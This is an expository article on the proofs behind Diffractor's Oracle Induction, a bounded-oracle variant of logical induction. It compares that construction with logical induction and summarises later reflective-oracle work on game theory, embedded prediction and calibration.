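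Some markets give traders a reason to reveal their forecasts. With an automated market maker, a program that adjusts the price after every trade, an informed trader can secure an expected profit by moving the price exactly to their own forecast. An OI trader has a fixed weight in the mixture and can't choose how far to move the price. The game rewards it only for pushing the market's distribution in the right direction. Diffractor found this "slightly worrying" because it means we can't interpret a trader's bets as its beliefs. The proof is unaffected because it assumes nothing about why traders bet as they do.

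### Sampling errors

The proof follows the same three steps as the one for logical induction. OI estimates its probabilities by binary search, so Diffractor also has to show that the accumulated error always stays small.

Lemma 1 deals with a single bet. Suppose the search narrows each probability to an interval of width ε, and every world has a probability of at least *n*ε. OI chooses each bit by dividing one estimate by another, and both are within ε/2 of the true values. The denominator is at least *n* times ε, so the result is off by at most a factor of (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1). For a world of *L* bits, the probability of sampling it is within a factor of

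((*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1))ᴸ

of its true conditional probability.

Lemma 2 shows that *n* can be as large as *l*(*t*) × 2ᵗ⁺⁴. The uniform share gives every world a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺³⁾ × 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵗ⁾, and the formula for the search depth *d*(*t*) follows from this. The first *l*(*t*) + *t* + 3 rounds shrink the interval to the size of that minimum, and the remaining ⌈log₂ *l*(*t*)⌉ + *t* + 4 rounds shrink it further by a factor of at least *n*. On day 10, with 20 bits, these are 33 and 19 rounds, and *n* is 327,680. Diffractor's statement of the lemma mistakenly describes the probabilities as "bounded above" by *n*ε, but the proof establishes a lower bound, which the later steps use.

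### Theorem 1: a large enough budget changes nothing

Suppose a trader exploits the market and never loses more than *b* dollars in any plausible world. By Theorem 1, some finite budget leaves all its bets unchanged. In logical induction, a budget slightly above the trader's worst loss is enough, because the algorithm calculates losses exactly. OI's budget check instead rounds against the trader, so it may record a loss larger than the real one.

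Diffractor bounds the difference by adding up three errors. Ignoring days when the trader put almost nothing on the world in question adds less than 5/64 of a dollar in total. Sampling errors and rounding *P*(*x*) up together add less than 1/4 of a dollar. Rounding *T*(*x*) down adds at most 1 dollar, because the error on each of the *t* days is at most about 1/*t* of that day's payoff. The recorded loss is therefore less than *b* + 85/64, or about *b* + 1.33.

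The check cancels a bet only if the recorded loss is greater than the budget minus 1 dollar. If a trader never loses more than *b* dollars, a budget of *b* + 3 is therefore always enough to avoid cancellations. For example, a trader that never loses more than 5 dollars has a recorded loss below 6.33, and with a budget of 8 the check cancels a bet only if that loss is above 7. The budgeted trader therefore makes the same bets as the original and exploits the market too.

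### Theorem 2: the supertrader inherits the gains

The next step needs a limit on how much the other budgeted traders can lose, since their losses could cancel out the exploiter's gains. Errors can also favour a trader, because OI may overestimate the probability that a bet gives to a world. Lemma 4 shows that these overestimates hide less than 1/4 of a dollar of a trader's losses. In the worst case, a trader with budget *b* has lost *b* − 3/4, but the check records a loss of only *b* − 1 and lets it bet once more. It then loses another dollar, for a total of *b* + 1/4. After that it can output only the null constraint, which costs nothing.

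The supertrader gives budget *b* a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. The average budget is therefore 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2 dollars, and the supertrader can lose at most 2 + 1/4 = 9/4 dollars. The corresponding limit for logical induction is 2 dollars.

If a program with weight *w* exploits the market under budget *b*, the supertrader's total is at least *w* × 2⁻ᵇ times that trader's total, minus 9/4. For a 20-bit program with a budget of 8 dollars, this factor is 2⁻²⁸, so the program must gain about 604 million dollars before the supertrader is sure to break even. But an exploiting trader's gains have no upper limit, so the supertrader's gains have none either. Since the supertrader's losses never exceed 9/4, it also exploits the market.

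This argument treats the weights as constant, although OI draws only *f*(*t*) bits for the program and caps the budget on each day. Neither limit changes the bets, because a program that runs for *f*(*t*) steps can't read more than *f*(*t*) bits, and a trader can lose at most 1 dollar a day, so after fewer than *f*(*t*) days a budget above the cap has the same effect as one at the cap. OI can therefore include every trader from the first day, whereas logical induction adds them one at a time.

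### Theorem 3: the supertrader cannot exploit the market

Let *S*(*x*) be the fraction of its dollar that the supertrader puts on world *x*. With probability 1 − δ(*t*), OI draws a trader and a budget and samples from the resulting bet. This is the same mixture as the supertrader, apart from sampling errors. The market's probability for *x* is therefore at least

*P*(*x*) ≥ (1 − δ(*t*)) × ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))ᴸ × *S*(*x*).

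The supertrader's payoff *S*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) can exceed 1 only because of the uniform share and the sampling errors. Diffractor shows that together they allow a gain of less than 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day *t*. On day 10, sampling errors add at most about 1/4,000 of a dollar and the uniform share about 1/8,000, together less than half of the 1/1,024 allowed. The daily limits of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the supertrader can never gain more than 1 dollar in total, in any world. Garrabrant and colleagues obtain the same daily limit by searching for suitable prices, which OI doesn't need to do because the oracle's answers already make *P* match the mixture.

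The one-bit market shows how little the supertrader can gain. On day 1, traders with a total weight of 1/4 bet on 1 and the rest abstain, so the price of 1 is 17/19. If the bit is 1, those who bet each receive 19/17 dollars for the dollar they staked, a gain of about 12 cents. Since they make up a quarter of the supertrader, it gains about 3 cents, well below the limit of 50. If the bit is 0, they each lose their dollar and the supertrader loses 25 cents. Without the uniform share, the price would rise to 1 and the supertrader would gain nothing.

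The uniform share has to keep shrinking because if it stayed at 1/16, the bound on the supertrader's gain would be at least 1/15 of a dollar every day, and these daily bounds would add up without limit. But shrinking the share also lowers the minimum probability of a world, so OI has to search more deeply each day to measure it.

### Which traders the result covers

If a trader running in fewer than *f*(*t*) steps exploited OI, a budgeted version of it would too, and so would the supertrader. Theorem 3 rules this out, so no such trader can exploit OI.

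A time limit of *f*(*t*) = *t*² leaves out many polynomial-time traders. One that needs *t*³ steps would time out every day from day 2 onwards, so it would place no bets after day 1. Logical induction gives each trader its own time limit, but OI has a single limit for all traders. To cover every polynomial-time trader, *f* must eventually outgrow every polynomial, as 2ᵗ does.

A polynomial-time trader may still be too slow at first. One that needs *t*¹⁰⁰ steps exceeds 2ᵗ from day 2 until about day 1,000, and OI replaces its bets with the null constraint until then. If the trader could exploit the market, it could still do so after missing finitely many days. On any one day it can lose at most 1 dollar and receive at most 1/*P*(*x*), which is finite because the uniform share keeps *P*(*x*) above zero. The missed days therefore change its total by a bounded amount, which can't make unbounded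 gains bounded. The version that misses those days runs within *f*(*t*), so the theorems apply to it. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar argument for traders that join their market late.

A faster-growing *f* requires a stronger oracle. With *f*(*t*) = 2ᵗ, OI has to simulate traders for 2ᵗ steps, so the oracle must be accurate about programs whose running time grows exponentially. The theorems cover only bets on the first *l*(*t*) bits, because OI deletes the rest of every constraint. The designer must therefore make *l* grow fast enough to include the statements traders might bet on, which also increases the running time the oracle has to handle.

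## What carries over from logical induction, and later work on reflective oracles

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their results about logical inductors by supposing that a market lacks some good property and describing a trader that would exploit it. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so every logical inductor must have the property. OI has it too if one of its own traders can place equivalent bets. That trader must use a formula that a program can evaluate in polynomial time, and its orders must stay within the 1-dollar limit on worst-case losses.

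According to *Bounded Oracle Induction*, almost all the traders in the original proofs qualify. So if OI's time limit and worlds grow fast enough, its probabilities converge, it learns to assign high probability to easily listed sequences of theorems before they are proved, and it gives unpredictable digits of π the right frequencies. Its probability for a statement that the axioms leave open also never converges to 0 or 1. If the price of such a statement sank towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on it when the price fell below 1/2, another 25 cents below 1/4, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share, and some plausible world always makes the statement true, so the trader's possible gains have no limit. The trader spends at most 1 dollar in total, so an OI trader can copy it.

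Other traders have to scale down their orders first. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the market prices the three possible outputs at 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30. A trader that sells one share of each collects 1.10 dollars and pays out only 1 dollar. The extreme worst case counts all three sales as losses, which total 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.90 dollars. Selling half a share of each reduces this to 0.95 dollars, and the trader still makes 5 cents every time. Dividing every order by the same constant divides all gains and losses by that constant, so a trader that exploits the market still does so afterwards. This helps only if the trader's daily stakes have an upper limit, because otherwise they eventually pass 1 dollar whatever the constant.

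### Two properties still in doubt

Diffractor names two theorems whose traders need more than scaling: affine unbiasedness from feedback, and closure under conditioning.

Unbiasedness from feedback applies to sequences of statements where a fast program can determine whether each one is true before the market prices the next. On these sequences, the average difference between price and truth value goes to zero. Without feedback, logical induction guarantees only that the average difference keeps returning close to zero, and it may move away in between. The "affine" version of the theorem also covers combinations of statements, such as 3 shares of one minus 2 of another.

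Those swings would ruin a trader with fixed stakes, because its losses could grow without limit before the market's errors turned in its favour. The trader in the original proof instead starts with 1 dollar and always bets a fixed fraction of its current wealth, so it can never lose more than that dollar. Suppose the market keeps pricing statements at 50 cents when 80% of them are true, and the trader buys 0.1 shares for every dollar it has. Its wealth rises by 5% when a statement is true and falls by 5% when it is false, so it grows by about a third every ten rounds. After about 104 rounds, a single purchase costs more than 1 dollar. Making every order a thousand times smaller only delays this until about round 344.

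The trader could probably avoid the problem by setting aside its profit whenever its dollar grows to 2 dollars, then starting again with 1. Its stakes would stay bounded, and it could never lose more than 1 dollar overall. If the market's average error kept returning to a level that favoured the trader, the trader would double its dollar repeatedly, and the profits set aside would grow without limit. A full proof would have to show that small errors in estimating old prices don't make the trader miscalculate when it last started again.

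Closure under conditioning lets a universal inductor incorporate the axioms of a theory. In the simplest case, the market's probabilities conditional on an unproved statement *H* form a logical inductor for a theory with *H* as an extra axiom. OI can instead receive axioms through its deductive process, but it would need closure under conditioning to serve as a single inductor for many theories.

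The proof has to turn any trader that exploits the conditional probabilities into one that exploits the market itself. To imitate buying a share of *A* at its conditional price, a trader can buy one share of "*A* and *H*" and sell *P*(*A* given *H*) shares of *H*. The costs cancel, and the trade has no effect if *H* is false. Sales reverse this trade and can break the 1-dollar limit. If the conditional price is 99.5 cents, someone who sells 100 shares risks only 50 cents. To imitate this sale, the trader sells 100 shares of "*A* and *H*" and buys 99.5 shares of *H*. In the worst case, "*A* and *H*" is true while *H* is false, which is impossible but still counts as a loss of 100 dollars. This loss grows without limit as the conditional price approaches 1 dollar, because the trader can sell more shares for the same risk.

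In the betting game, the new trader can imitate the old one more simply. With probability *P*(*H*), it makes the old trader's bet with *H* added to the constraint. Otherwise it bets that *H* is false. Suppose *P*(*H*) is 0.5 and the old trader bets on a constraint *B* whose probability given *H* is 0.25, so its 1-dollar bet pays 4 dollars if *B* is true. The new trader puts 50 cents on "*B* and *H*", which has probability 0.125, and 50 cents on not-*H*. It receives 4 dollars if both *B* and *H* are true, nothing if only *H* is true, and its dollar back if *H* is false. Its results match the old trader's whenever *H* is true, and no bet exceeds 1 dollar.

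Diffractor's Conjecture 1 is that both theorems can be repaired using traders that risk at most 1 dollar a day and exploit any market that violates either one. For conditioning, the conjecture covers only conditional markets that a trader with the same limit could exploit. If the conjecture holds, OI has all the "nice properties" of logical induction. The two repairs sketched here suggest that the conjecture holds, though both still need careful bounds on rounding errors. Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation.

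Conjecture 2 is that some oracle inductor resists all polynomial-time OI traders but can be exploited by a polynomial-time trader from logical induction, and that the reverse also holds. Diffractor's reason is that OI traders can make bets too long for a trader in logical induction to write out, while logical induction allows larger daily stakes and formulas that take too long to evaluate. The conjecture also seems to be open, but Diffractor considered only Conjecture 1 critical to showing that OI is as powerful as a logical inductor. Both kinds of inductor could resist every trader in the original proofs and still differ on more exotic traders.

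### Changing the time limit

Garrabrant shows in *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* that a market built to resist polynomial-time traders contains others that resist traders with far more time. For example, a logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each number the square of the one before, form a market that resists every exponential-time trader.

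The proof turns an exponential-time trader on the sparse market into a polynomial-time trader on the full one. Suppose the trader needs 2 to the power *n*² steps on its *n*th day. On its fifth day it needs about 34 million steps, but that day is number 4.3 billion in the full market, so even a trader allowed only as many steps as the day number has enough time. The new trader makes the old one's trades on the sparse days and does nothing on the others. If the old trader exploited the sparse market, the new one would exploit the full market, which no polynomial-time trader can do. The converse fails because a market can resist exponential-time traders on the sparse days while its prices on the other days never settle.

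The same argument should work for OI, because a trader can skip a day by outputting the null constraint. It works even when *f*(*t*) = *t*², a limit too low to cover all polynomial-time traders on the full market. This limit allows about 10¹⁹ steps on day 4.3 billion, and on the sparse days it eventually exceeds the number of steps any exponential-time trader needs. But with worlds of 2*t* bits, the oracle must handle programs that run for about *t*⁵ steps, or 10⁴⁸ on that day. Using only some of the days therefore doesn't reduce the computation a strong inductor requires.

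### How soon the beliefs become good

All these guarantees concern the long run. A blogger who goes by Rob argued that this makes the logical induction criterion too weak to identify good algorithms. The criterion rules out unlimited profits for a trader, but it doesn't limit how long the market can take to correct the error the trader exploits. The original algorithm also adds traders one at a time, so on any given day it has considered only finitely many of them. If it stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number, every theorem in the paper would fail, but nobody alive would see a different price. Rob compared this to finding the root of an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, a method that converges but isn't worth using for that reason alone.

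Kosoy, who had applied similar methods to forecasting, accepted that the criterion is weak on its own but thought it a necessary first step. No method can learn every pattern by a fixed date, because two hypotheses might make the same predictions until long after that date. Bayesian reasoning has the same limitation, and how fast it learns depends on how probable the true hypothesis was at the start. Kosoy also gave a bound on each trader's winnings that depends on the trader's weight in the mixture. This bound limits the market's total mistakes but doesn't give a date by which they must end. Rob thought results for a particular good ordering of traders would matter more, and Kosoy suggested weighting time-limited traders by the length of their programs.

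OI uses almost exactly that weighting, and it includes every trader from the first day. Its proofs also give a bound like Kosoy's. For example, if a trader has a 20-bit program and never loses more than 5 dollars, budgets of 8 dollars or more don't change its bets. Those budgets have a combined weight of 1/128. The supertrader can gain at most 1 dollar, and losses elsewhere in the mixture can offset at most 9/4 dollars of winnings, so the trader can win at most 3.25 × 2²⁰ × 128 dollars, or about 436 million.

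That guarantee holds for any finite period, so Rob's complaint about traders that have not yet joined is much weaker here. However, the bound doubles with each extra bit in a trader's program, and in practice a trader gets no weight until it can finish within *f*(*t*) steps. The main criticism therefore still applies to OI, as does Kosoy's reply that no inductor could learn everything by a fixed date.

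### Reception and the search for a reflective AIXI

The 2018 posts attracted little attention. In LessWrong's archive, *Bounded Oracle Induction* has 25 points and its companion, *Oracle Induction Proofs*, has 5, and neither has comments. No later paper seems to cite them. Diffractor went on to write mainly about infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions.

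The posts belong to agent foundations, the study of idealized reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. Fallenstein and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that a Solomonoff inductor with a reflective oracle could model an environment that contained it. Diffractor saw a close parallel between such a predictor and OI, and hoped this parallel would lead to a variant of AIXI, the idealized planning agent, and that ideas from the variant might then be applied to logical induction. In *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, Diffractor had also thought that bounded oracles could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, AIXI with limits on running time and program length. Nobody appears to have built this reflective version, but work on oracles without time limits has continued.

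In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to study players who learn about each other. A Bayesian player can learn an opponent's strategy if it gave that strategy some probability from the start. If the opponent is also a Bayesian modelling the player, each player's beliefs have to include strategies that depend on the other's beliefs. Finding a broad class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class is known as the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with the class of strategies that a program can compute using a reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy, and players who use its strategies converge to approximate Nash equilibria in known repeated games.

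A 2016 conference version focused on unknown games, where players draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and act on it. The longer paper adds a correct proof for the original problem, ordinary Bayesian players in known games. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions, and shows that programs can approximate all these strategies in the limit. A bounded oracle is fully computable, but nobody has proved similar results about games for it.

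In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues go further towards the agent Diffractor wanted. Their agents treat themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions along with everything else. For this the paper defines a reflective universal inductor, a weighted mixture of programs that can all query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. Given a bit, a history and a threshold, the oracle answers whether the mixture gives that bit a probability above the threshold after that history. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists and that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth in any universe it includes. They leave open whether there is only one solution for a given set of weights.

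This design resembles OI, whose traders may also query only the probabilities of the mixture they belong to. The reflective universal inductor has no budgets or time limit. It learns by Bayesian updating, so programs that predicted well gain influence, while OI's traders keep fixed weights and lose influence only when they exceed their budgets. Programs in the new mixture must also specify how many queries they will make before choosing each bit, so its agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a standard reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future. The benefit of this restriction is that programs that never halt contribute nothing to the prediction, whereas a standard reflective oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily.

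### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum comes closest to the theorems of logical induction. Her predictor is a Solomonoff inductor with a reflective oracle, and her key step is to show that its mixture already contains every hypothesis a program can compute from its forecasts. Ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks this property because its forecasts are not computable. Kusum can therefore correct a suspected error in the predictor's forecasts and use the result as a competing hypothesis. The predictor gives every hypothesis in its mixture some initial weight, so none can outperform it by more than a fixed factor, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description.

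Suppose the predictor keeps giving a probability of 0.5 to bits that are 1 in 80% of cases, while a competitor gives 0.525. The competitor's advantage is the probability it gives to the whole observed sequence divided by the probability the predictor gives to it. Each 1 multiplies this advantage by 1.05, and each 0 multiplies it by 0.95. The trader's wealth in the feedback example changed by the same factors, so the advantage also grows by a third every ten bits. If the competitor's description and the fixed overhead total 100 bits, the advantage can't exceed 2¹⁰⁰, so the error can last for only about 2,400 bits.

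Kusum uses this method to prove that the predictor's average error goes to zero on every sequence, including sequences that no program could generate. The same holds if one weights the errors by any computable function of the forecast, as long as the total weight grows without limit. The predictor is therefore calibrated. If it gives enough bits a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, the frequency of 1s among those bits ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it.

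A logical inductor's average error is guaranteed to converge to zero only if feedback is timely. Kusum's predictor always gets timely feedback because it sees each bit before forecasting the next. Logical induction also covers statements whose truth may take a very long time to discover, and its weights can depend on the whole history of prices. Its algorithm is computable, unlike Kusum's oracle, which has no time limit.

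Kusum also proves a bound of the kind Kosoy had expected for forecasting with incomplete models, which restrict some predictions and leave others open. An example is the rule that every even bit repeats the bit before it, with the odd bits unrestricted. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if someone uses its forecasts to choose the odd bits. Kusum's predictor learns it, and its expected number of large errors has a limit that depends on the length of the rule's description. If that length and the overhead total 100 bits, the predictor is expected to miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times.

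She cites *Logical Induction* but not the 2018 posts, although OI has a time-limited counterpart of her key step, in which a trader can query the market's probabilities, correct a suspected error and bet on the result. The main difference is that her competitors' advantages multiply over time, while an OI trader stakes a new dollar each day.
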